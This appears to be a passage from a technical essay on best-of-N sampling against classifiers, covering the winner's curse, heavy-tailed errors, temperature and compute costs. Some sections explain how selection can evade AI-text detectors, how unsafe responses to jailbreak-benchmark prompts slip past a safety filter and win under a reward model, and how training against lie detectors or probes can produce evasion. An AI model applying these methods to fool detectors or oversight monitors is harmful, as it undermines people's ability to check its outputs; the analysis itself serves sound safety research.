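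The test's error rates also have to stay the same from draw to draw. In a single run of best-of-N they do, because the reference model does not change. They may shift once the scores influence what the model writes next, for example if someone rewrites the prompt after seeing which outputs pass, or trains the model on the highest-scoring outputs. MacDermott acknowledges that ordinary machine learning validation works partly this way, since developers use earlier scores to choose their next experiment. He still considers it much closer to random search than to training on the score, and points out that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

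A published reply objects to the sharp line between training and validation because very few measures of good behaviour are completely uncorrelated with what training already rewards. Training has therefore usually optimised for a test to some degree, even if nobody trained on it directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also treats this as a matter of degree, and asks how much the blind spots of the evaluation detectors overlap with those of the training detectors. The essay quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Nanda expects that after training against a frozen probe, developers could probably train a new one that still works. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which might leave the model with nothing that a probe can easily read.

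The reply uses the same odds formula as MacDermott but lets both factors depend on how developers train the model. Training against a test tends to make the test less informative but may also make good candidates more common, and the final odds depend on the product of these two effects. In MacDermott's example, resampling raises the share of good candidates from 10% to 50%. If training against the test made it uninformative but raised the share of good candidates to 60%, training would do better than resampling. Experiments that train models against lie detectors have produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others.

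The reply is right that the 10% figure for training is not a general law, but this does not affect the 50% figure for resampling. The training figure matters for best-of-N mainly because of how the reference model was trained. A chatbot trained on human preferences already avoids many obvious insults, so a filter may miss a larger share of the toxic texts it still writes. In that case, error rates measured on a general collection of comments would overstate the filter's reliability for that chatbot.

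Finally, MacDermott's calculation accepts the first candidate that passes, whereas best-of-N returns the one with the highest score. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish these as verification and ranking. For ranking, the quantity to know is how likely a text is to be good given its exact score s, and selection leaves this unchanged:

$$P_N(\text{good}\mid s)=P(\text{good}\mid s)$$

The equation holds because the program chooses by score alone and breaks ties at random. A winner that scores 0.9 is therefore as likely to be good as any other text from the reference model with that score.

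Researchers who study how people adapt to a classifier have to assume a similar rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the observed relationship between people's features and their true quality still holds after they change those features. Classical work in the field assumed instead that such changes do not affect true quality.

Best-of-N selection favors the highest scores, which can undo the benefit of the test. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 180 pass, and half of those are good. Suppose 10 of the 180 share the top score, and 9 of those 10 are bad. Taking the first candidate that passes still gives a good one 50% of the time. Best-of-300 returns one of the top scorers about 95% of the time, and only 10% of them are good. This brings the share of good candidates back close to the base rate, although nobody has trained on the test or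 altered a candidate. If all ten top scorers were good, the test could have the same 90% accuracy, but best-of-300 would return a good candidate more than 95% of the time.

### What an ideal detector would select

An AI-text detector cannot read a text's origin from its words. At best it can compare how likely a person and the model were to write them. For a given prompt, let h(y) be the probability that a human writer produces the text y, and p(y) the probability that the reference model does. An ideal detector would know the ratio

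$$r(y)=\frac{h(y)}{p(y)}$$

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use this ratio to correct the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. When half the samples are real, a perfect discriminator outputs the probability that a sample is real, D = h/(h + p), so the ratio r is D/(1 − D).

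Their procedure draws a sample y and accepts it with probability r(y)/M, where M is the largest value that r can take. The probability of drawing and accepting y is

$$p(y)\times\frac{h(y)}{p(y)\,M}=\frac{h(y)}{M}$$

This is proportional to h(y), so the accepted samples follow the real distribution exactly. The proof assumes the generator can produce everything that occurs in the real data. On average, the procedure draws M samples for each one it accepts.

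Selecting the highest ratio gives a very different result. Suppose every text has one of three styles: polished, plain or full of typos. The model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and people write them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, so the ratios of human to model frequency are 0.5, 1.33 and 3.

| Procedure | Polished | Plain | Full of typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
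| Human writers | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Accept with probability r/M | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Accept if r is at least 1 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Best-of-4 | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| Best-of-16 | under 0.1% | 18.5% | 81.5% |

Best-of-16 nearly always returns the style that most strongly suggests a human author, although most people do not write that way. The threshold also fails to reproduce human writing, because it removes every polished text, some of which people write. Azadi and colleagues make the same point about thresholds, arguing that a faithful procedure has to keep a few of the samples that the generator overproduces, because those samples also occur in the real data.

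With proportional acceptance, the texts would be indistinguishable from human writing, and any detector that used only the words would have an AUROC of 0.5. Judged by origin, this would be complete evasion because a machine would still have written every text, even though the procedure exploits no mistake in the detector. With best-of-16, however, texts full of typos are 2.7 times as common among the winners as among human texts, and a second detector designed to account for the selection could use that difference.

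Azadi and colleagues list several practical obstacles: training never yields the perfect discriminator, the generator and the real data overlap only partly, and M has to be estimated. In their ImageNet experiments, 98.9% of samples initially had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. They added an adjustable constant so that more samples would be accepted, which gives up the exact guarantee. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) describes the method as requiring a lot of computation and being inefficient when time is limited.

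On a test pattern of 25 clusters of points, the adjusted method still raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. On ImageNet, it raised the Inception Score, which a separate image classifier computes, from 62.4 to 76.1. The distance between the generated and real images in that classifier's features fell from 14.8 to 13.6.

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues applied the idea to language in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020). They trained a classifier to separate human passages from a language model's continuations and used its output to estimate r. For each prompt, they drew 10,000 continuations of 40 tokens and picked one at random, with probability proportional to its estimated r. Best-of-10,000 would use the same candidates and scores but always return the one with the highest estimated r.

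On 333 news prompts, human raters preferred text resampled with the strongest classifier to the original model's text in 59% of cases. Raters still preferred the real human continuation to one from an improved version of the system in 55% of cases. Deng and colleagues caution that the method depends on a strong base model. With a weak one, the classifier only learns to spot obvious flaws, and finding a human-like text would take an impractical number of samples.

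Selecting AI-written text for how human it looks can lead readers to judge it human more often than text written by people. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked people whether a person or an AI had written dating, job and home-rental profiles. In the main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52% of the time, but their guesses agreed with each other more often than chance would predict. The researchers trained classifiers to predict those guesses, then used the classifiers to select AI-written profiles that people would take for human. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles written by people.

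These classifiers were far from ideal detectors. They correctly predicted participants' guesses only about 58% of the time, and they had learned people's often mistaken beliefs about human writing. Participants took first-person wording and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither was significantly associated with who had written a profile.

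## How selection amplifies a classifier's mistakes

Best-of-N selects texts by total score alone, so it picks both texts that lack the target property and texts that the classifier wrongly judges to lack it. The proportion of each depends on the classifier's errors, especially those among the highest-scoring texts.

### Score as true value plus error

Let V be a text's true value, meaning how free it really is of the target property, and let Z be the classifier's error on that text. The score is then

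$$S=V+Z$$

For toxicity, V could be the average civility rating from a large panel of careful readers. Suppose that V and Z are independent and normally distributed across the candidates for one prompt, both with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this as the simplest model of an imperfect reward model. Texts that score s then have an average true value of

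$$E[V\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}=\rho^2 s$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so the formula holds for winners as well. In the score's own units, the true value rises by ρ² times as much as the score. True values vary less than scores, by a factor of ρ, so **in standard deviations the true value rises by ρ times as much as the score**.

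With ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, the winner's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its true value is only 0.88 above. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of 2, so the winner scores 3.53 points above average. Of that, 0.88 is true value and 2.65 is error. Three quarters of the apparent gain is error, even though the score is a useful guide. Raising the true value by 1.77 standard deviations would take nearly 3,000 candidates with this classifier and 16 with a perfect one.

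Like the standard deviation, the correlation must be computed across candidates for the same prompt. If the target property is machine authorship, V is the same for every candidate, so ρ is zero and the entire gain in score is error.

### The winner's curse

The gap between the winner's score and its true value is called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions, where anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though each project's estimate averages zero.

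Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. When they chose the best of four rewrites by its score on 16 questions, its lead over the average rewrite on other questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on those 16, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06, and its errors were largest where the true effects had heavy tails.

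Their model also separates errors that all candidates share from errors specific to one candidate, and only the specific errors affect the ranking. If a detector scored every legal text 0.2 too low, it would flag too many legal texts at a fixed threshold, but best-of-N would still choose the same one.

The errors in Hu and Tang's systems come from testing on few questions, so testing on more reduces them. After many rounds of rewriting, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. A classifier lacks this remedy because its error on a given text is usually fixed, so scoring the text again gives the same wrong answer.

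### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

The normal model is fairly optimistic. If the candidates' errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the winner's average error can be as high as (N − 1)/√(2N − 1) standard deviations. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) traces this limit to 1954 and derives limits for other kinds of error. At N = 4 the limit is 1.13, slightly above the 1.03 expected with normal errors. At N = 256 it is 11.3, four times the normal figure. The shape of the error distribution therefore matters much more with hundreds of candidates than with a few.

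A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. To see why this matters, compare a good text with true value 1 and a bad text with true value 0. To reach a score of 10, the good text needs an error of 9 and the bad one an error of 10. What a score of 10 reveals about a text depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table shows how many times as likely the good text is to reach each score, for three error distributions:

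| Score | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Laplace (scale 1) | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | over 10<sup>43</sup> | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If the classifier's errors are normally distributed, the evidence that a text is good keeps getting stronger as its score rises. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger. With Student's t errors, which have heavy tails, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, because an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99.

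Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general result for true values with an upper limit. As N grows, the winner's true value approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, but levels off below it if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the winner's true value returns to the average of the unselected texts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for choosing texts that score above a very high threshold.

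Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent the problem in reinforcement learning. But squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 does not help best-of-N, which uses only their order.

Best-of-N avoids a more severe failure that Kwa and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence and gaining no true value. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N's reward grows no faster than a power of ln N for a broad class of tails, which excludes the heaviest ones, such as Student's t.

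The evidence that real scores have heavy tails is weak. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors also have light tails. The study tested reward models of that period, not toxicity filters or AI-text detectors.

Even light-tailed errors can make selection fail if their size depends on the true value. If all errors are normally distributed but vary more for bad texts than for good ones, the most extreme scores come mainly from bad texts. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's true value moves towards the value at which errors vary most, which can be worse than picking a candidate at random. In one of their simulations, the true value fell at large N even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Kwa and colleagues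 suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true reward has fallen in experiments with apparently light-tailed scores.

### False passes behind a safety filter

Many systems use two learned models in sequence. A safety classifier removes the candidates it flags, and a reward model then chooses the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this combination. In the paper, "safety hacking" means returning a false pass, which is an unsafe text that the classifier failed to flag.

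The failure has two steps, contamination and amplification. Contamination happens when the filter lets some unsafe texts through. Amplification happens if the reward model then scores those texts higher than their safe competitors. A larger N produces more unsafe texts that pass the filter, but also more safe texts, so the outcome depends on which group contains the text with the highest reward.

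For any reward level t, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{false pass wins})\ge\bigl(1-A(t)\bigr)^N-\bigl(1-A(t)-B(t)\bigr)^N$$

The first term is the probability that none of the N candidates is a safe pass with a reward above t. Subtracting the probability that no pass of either kind has a reward above t leaves the probability that only false passes do, in which case one of them must be selected. Swapping the roles of the safe and unsafe texts gives a matching upper bound.

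**As N grows, selecting a false pass becomes almost certain if a reward level t, which can rise with N, separates false passes from safe ones.** This requires the expected number of safe passes above t, N·A(t), to shrink towards zero while the expected number of false passes above t, N·B(t), grows without limit. For example, suppose no safe text can get a reward above 5, but 1% of draws are false passes that do. A false pass is then selected at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500.

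This condition concerns only the upper tails, so false passes can still get the highest reward even if they are rare and their average reward is low. If reward errors are normally distributed and true rewards have a limited range, the condition holds when the errors vary more on false passes than on safe ones.

The proof also works if the ranking uses the safety classifier's own score, in which case a single classifier both filters and selects.

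### A small average error is no protection

Wachi and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model has only two possible outputs. The unsafe output has probability q and the safe one has probability 1 − q. Both pass the filter, and the reward model slightly overrates the unsafe output, so the unsafe output wins whenever it appears among the candidates:

$$P(\text{false pass wins})=1-(1-q)^N\ge 1-e^{-Nq}$$

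Best-of-N sampling therefore selects a false pass more often than not once N reaches about 1/q, where q is the share of samples that are false passes. With q = 0.001, it selects a false pass 63% of the time at N = 1,000 and 95% of the time at N = 3,000.

Both models do very well on the usual measures. If the filter passes texts that score at least 0.95, its root-mean-square error in this example is 0.95·√q, or 0.03. The reward model's error also shrinks with √q. Reducing q to 0.0001 brings the filter's error below 0.01, but best-of-N still selects a false pass 63% of the time when N is 10,000. A rare mistake adds little to an average over all texts, but best-of-N may return that mistake every time it is sampled.

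This is the worst case, and it comes close to the general limit that selection can make a kind of text at most N times as likely.

The same arithmetic makes such a flaw hard to detect in a small trial. Gui and colleagues prove that errors confined to the top fraction d of scores can change the winner's average true value by at most N·d times the range of possible values. A trial with 16 candidates per prompt therefore provides almost no information about errors in the top 0.1% of scores, which begin to matter at around 1,000 candidates.

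### The simulation

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation of three kinds of text. Safe passes make up 39% of draws, false passes 1%, and unsuitable texts that the filter correctly rejects 60%. Safe passes have a true reward of 0.8 and false passes 0.2. The reward model adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe passes and 1.0 for false passes.

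In 5,000 trials at each N, the share of false passes among the returned texts rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the texts that passed kept the share of false passes near 2.3%, so the filter's errors alone do not explain the rise.

The expected maximum of a normal sample explains this. At N = 8,192, about 3,200 candidates are safe passes and 82 are false passes. The best safe pass gets a reward of about 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 1.5, and the best false pass about 0.2 + 1.0 × 2.4 = 2.6. The best false pass gets the higher reward because errors among false passes are five times as large, even though safe passes have a higher true reward and outnumber false passes 39 to 1.

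When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error of 0.2, the share of false passes fell to zero by N = 32, so more candidates made the system safer. But with an error of 0.6 for false passes, the share of false passes was 70% at N = 8,192.

### The language-model experiment

To test the effect on real text, Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. For each prompt they drew 256 responses at temperature 1 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Llama Guard 3 filtered out responses with a safety score below 0.95, and the Beaver reward model ranked the rest. The held-out judge was a classifier built for HarmBench.

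The share of returned responses that the HarmBench classifier classified as unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model instead of Beaver, the share fell to 6.8%. The candidate responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench classifications were the same in both cases.

An unsafe response can win because no safe response passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. Wachi and colleagues counted the two cases separately (the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding):

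| Reason for the unsafe result | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe response outscored a safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With more candidates, there was nearly always a safe alternative, so the first kind of failure became rare with either reward model. The change of sign came entirely from the second kind. Unsafe responses that passed had more of the very high rewards under Beaver, while safe responses had more of them under Skywork.

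Wachi and colleagues do not test why the two models differ, but the models' training suggests a reason. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained Beaver on judgements of helpfulness alone and left harm to a separate model. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Beaver may therefore give its highest rewards on harmful requests to the responses that comply most fully, which would make any mistake by the filter more serious. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained its model on 26 million pairs of responses with general preference labels and included safety in its evaluation. Such a model should be more likely to rank a refusal above a harmful answer.

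On this explanation, Beaver did what its developers trained it to do, but the combination failed because Beaver depended on an imperfect filter to remove harm.

The rates exclude prompts for which no response passed. As N grows, difficult prompts that rarely produce a passing response enter the count, which could by itself raise the unsafe share. This change also affects a random choice among the passing responses, but the unsafe share for best-of-N with Beaver rose increasingly above that baseline.

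The result was weaker when ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard as the filter. The unsafe share under Beaver rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The pattern was the same, as failures because no safe response was available fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while failures because an unsafe response beat a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%.

The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so these rates of harm are approximate. Skywork's favourable result covers only N up to 256, and Wachi and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee the same ranking further out in the tail.

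### More missed errors, fewer errors overall

An experiment with simulated robots shows that amplified false passes do not always make the whole system worse. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled possible robot movements and used a simulator to predict whether each was safe and how much it would advance the task. They added errors to the simulator's predictions and compared the results with those of an accurate simulator.

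In one analysis, the researchers kept only movements with no predicted violation and chose the one with the highest task score. When the predicted object positions contained random errors, unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. They applied the rule to the same recorded situations each time, so the increase came from the additional candidates.

The main experiments instead used a weighted sum of the safety and task scores. Across all 60 task settings and three types of simulator error, the share of attempts with a safety violation fell slightly, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. Selection avoided more violations because the simulator predicted them correctly than it added because the simulator missed them. An accurate simulator would have cut the share to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated most of the possible reduction.

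### Staying close to the filtered distribution

Amplification requires selection to concentrate on a small group of texts, so limiting that concentration limits the damage. Let κ be the share of false passes among all texts that pass the filter, and P their share among the texts that selection returns. Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$|P-\kappa|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

C measures concentration as the average, over the returned texts, of the ratio of a text's probability under selection to its probability under a random choice among passing texts. If the choice is random, C = 1 and P = κ. For best-of-N among N passing texts with continuous scores, C = N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the bound becomes useless as N grows.

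Their remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps C below a fixed limit at any N. It first clips the rewards to a range of width R, then gives each passing candidate the weight

$$\max\left(0,\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where r is the clipped reward, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the weights average 1. The program draws one candidate at random in proportion to these weights. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β. In the simulation, R was 4, so with β = 1 no candidate could become more than five times as likely as under a random choice, even with thousands of candidates.

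For the simulation's κ of 2.5%, the upper bound on the false-pass share is 34%. The actual share at N = 8,192 was 1.5%. With β = 0.02, which permits much stronger selection, it was 15%.

The bound limits improvement as well as harm. In the language-model experiment with Skywork, whose ranking favoured safe responses, the cautious method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. With Beaver, where strong selection did harm, the cautious method stayed closer to the random-choice baseline than ordinary best-of-N did.

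Nor can the method identify the false passes that the filter has already admitted. Even with no reward-based selection at all, their share remains κ. Reducing κ takes a more accurate filter, and Wachi and colleagues show how accuracy limits it:

$$\kappa\le\frac{(\text{root-mean-square error of the filter})^2}{b^2\,w}$$

Here b is the filter's threshold and w is the share of all draws that pass. With an error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and a pass rate of 80%, at most 1.4% of passing texts are unsafe. If only 5% of draws pass, with the same error and threshold, that limit rises to 22%.

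## What samples and temperature cost

A low pass rate makes a filter's verdict less reliable and increases the number of samples needed to find a passing text. That number depends on whether the aim is to clear a fixed threshold or to get the highest possible score.

### Draws needed for a pass

For a prompt with pass rate w (the chance that one draw passes),

$$P(\text{at least one pass})=1-(1-w)^N\qquad E[\text{draws until the first pass}]=\frac{1}{w}$$

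With w = 0.01, the first pass takes 100 draws on average. The chance of at least one pass in 100 draws is 63%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299 draws. Half of runs succeed within 69 draws, but a few very long runs raise the mean.

| Pass rate | Mean draws to first pass | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

For small w, the last column is close to 3/w. Conversely, if none of 299 draws passes, the pass rate is probably below 1%.

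The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to the average pass rate across prompts of mixed difficulty gives too optimistic a forecast. The formula also counts both true and false passes. If half of the passing texts are false passes, getting a true pass takes twice as many draws on average as getting any pass, and the detector's verdict does not distinguish between the two.

### Draws needed for a higher maximum

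With no threshold to stop at, each further gain costs more than the last. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected best of N exceeds the average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This estimate is a little too high at practical sizes (3.72 standard deviations for N = 1,000, compared with an exact value of 3.24), but it shows how slowly the maximum grows. Going from 2 candidates to 4 adds 0.47 standard deviations for two extra draws, while going from 256 to 1,000 adds 0.42 for 744.

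A threshold far up the same bell curve is just as costly:

| Threshold above the average score | Pass rate | Mean draws to first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 741 |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 31,600 |

Long texts make this worse when the score is an average over their parts, because good and bad parts cancel out. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed for a given gain in such a score grows exponentially with the length of the text. Suppose each sentence gets an independent score with a standard deviation of 1, and the text's score is their average. The square-root formula then gives a minimum of 12 candidates for a gain of 0.5 on a 20-sentence text, 148 for 40 sentences and about 22,000 for 80.

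### The full price

Best-of-N generates N complete texts, runs the classifier on each, and keeps one. If scoring a text takes a tenth as much compute as writing it, best-of-16 takes 17.6 times as much compute as writing one unscored text. Some detectors take a lot of compute, such as Binoculars, which runs two language models over every candidate. Sharing a prompt across all N candidates can save some compute, since serving software can reuse the work already done on a shared beginning, as Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) note in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*.

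Delay is a separate cost. A computer with enough capacity can write all N candidates at once, so the wait is roughly the time for the longest one plus its score. Resampling until a text passes needs fewer draws for a given win rate, but if it draws one text at a time the waits add up. Drawing in batches is a compromise. At a 1% pass rate:

| Batch size | Mean rounds of waiting | Mean texts written |
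|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 158 |

Batches of 10 cut the waiting time by almost 90% for about 5% more computation. Batches of 100 cut it much further, but generate many texts beyond the first one that passes the classifier.

### Selecting block by block

In the example with 80 sentences, selecting whole texts took about 22,000 candidates. Choosing the better of two candidates for each sentence would raise the average by 0.56 at any length, and for 80 sentences it would require writing only 160.

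Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a practical version in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The reference model writes K continuations of M tokens each, a scorer ranks them, and the program keeps the best one, then repeats from there. For the same K, this takes about as much generation as ordinary best-of-K, but in their experiments it reached the same reward with a K up to ten times smaller. Text also starts to appear after the first M-token block, whereas best-of-K has to finish every candidate first.

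Unfinished texts are hard to score because a toxicity filter or AI-text detector built for complete documents may be inaccurate on the first 30 words. Mudgal and colleagues therefore train a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the score a text will get if the reference model finishes it. In one version, the reference model writes complete texts, the reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from each partial text. The trained scorer also worked with a base model that was not used in its training, so one scorer may work for several models.

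*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on 1,024 prompts, with 256-token responses. Selecting among 4 candidates for each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on whole responses. Blockwise selection generates a quarter as much text but needs 64 scorer calls per prompt instead of 16. The scorer can be much smaller than the language model, so the extra calls take little compute.

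Block-by-block selection can optimise strongly even with few samples, because each block adds its own shift. Mudgal and colleagues bound the total KL divergence by the usual best-of-K formula multiplied by the number of blocks. With K = 4 and eight blocks, the bound is 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for one selection among four whole texts. Ordinary best-of-N reaches the same bound at an N of about 440. Block-by-block selection therefore makes hard selection possible with fewer samples, but it also takes fewer samples to reach the false passes that hard selection can amplify. The prefix scorer also adds errors.

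### Moving the cost to training

Another option is to run best-of-N once on a large set of prompts and train the model to imitate the highest-scoring outputs. Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example, and mention several later methods for distilling best-of-N into a model's weights. After training, each request needs only one sample and no classifier call.

This training saves compute overall only if people use the model enough. Suppose a developer runs best-of-16 on 10,000 prompts, which requires generating 160,000 texts, and the training takes as much compute as generating another 140,000. Each later request requires 15 fewer texts, so the developer recovers the equivalent of 300,000 texts after 20,000 requests, ignoring the compute used for scoring.

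Mudgal and colleagues point out that methods that change the generator are efficient to run but hard to adjust to a different reward. If the detector changes, best-of-N sampling can use the new one immediately, while a trained generator needs another round of training.

### Temperature and the variety of candidates

Temperature changes how much the N candidates differ from one another and what score a typical candidate gets before selection.

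As an example of the first effect, suppose a model at a low temperature writes the same text 90% of the time and a new text otherwise. Sixteen draws then contain 2.6 different texts on average, and 19% of the time all sixteen are identical. If the repeated text always fails the detector and new texts pass 10% of the time, the pass rate per draw is 1%, and best-of-16 finds a pass 15% of the time. At a higher temperature where every text is new and still passes 10% of the time, best-of-16 succeeds 81% of the time. The sixteen low-temperature draws therefore have an effective N of about 1.5, measured in draws at the higher temperature.

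When the aim is a high score, a lower temperature makes best-of-N less effective by narrowing the spread of scores. If it halves the standard deviation without changing the average, best-of-16 gains 0.88 times the original standard deviation, about as much as best-of-3 gains at the original temperature.

Variety does not always help. If the model's most likely text passes the detector, raising the temperature lowers the pass rate from 91% to 10%. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, states generally that for a single prompt, variety affects the chance of a pass only through the pass rate w. The draws remain independent even when texts repeat, so the chance of at least one pass in N draws is exactly 1 − (1 − w)<sup>N</sup>.

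A well-known formula for the effective number of samples answers a different question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take it from survey statistics, where people from one household resemble each other:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the results of two draws on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, then n = 100 draws per prompt count as 9.2 independent ones, and no number of draws counts as more than 10. This limits how precisely the draws can measure an average pass rate over many prompts, but not the chance of finding a pass on one prompt. The correlation comes from some prompts being harder than others, and Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between draws once they accounted for the prompt.

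### The best temperature for repeated sampling

Most of the recent evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems, where answers can be checked automatically. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. At temperature zero, all samples are identical, so the success rate is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures, the output becomes nonsense and the success rate falls towards zero.

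Text quality can fall suddenly as temperature rises. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy rose slowly with temperature and then jumped. It stayed low at the same high temperatures when the researchers made the model follow its own temperature-zero text, so flatter probabilities alone did not explain the jump. They propose that one badly chosen token makes further mistakes more likely, until the text no longer recovers. The best temperature for repeated sampling was close to where the jump began, at about 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task.

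Other experiments show the same pattern. *CarBoN* (2025) tested best-of-N on math problems with a small Llama model at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. Extra samples added little at the lowest temperatures, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) looked for the highest score on two open-ended math problems, which is closer to using best-of-N with a detector. Temperature 1.0 gave a higher maximum score than 0.5 or 1.1, but this was a preliminary test with only two runs per setting.

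Researchers have often found that the best temperature rises with the number of samples. Jeong cites Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, which did best at about 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. Du and colleagues saw the same rise, but it slowed beyond 32 samples. The usual explanation is that variety helps more when there are more samples. Jeong shows that this is incomplete, because the best temperature for any single prompt is the one with the highest w, whatever N is. The rise comes from averaging over prompts that respond differently to temperature.

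In Jeong's example, half of the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.25 + 0.15T. With one draw, the best temperature is 0, because raising it lowers the pass rate on easy prompts more than it raises the pass rate on hard ones. With 10 draws, the easy prompts nearly always succeed anyway, so the hard ones matter more and the best temperature is 0.67. The best temperature commonly rises with the number of draws, but not always. In a second example with different numbers, it starts at 1 and falls towards 0.42.

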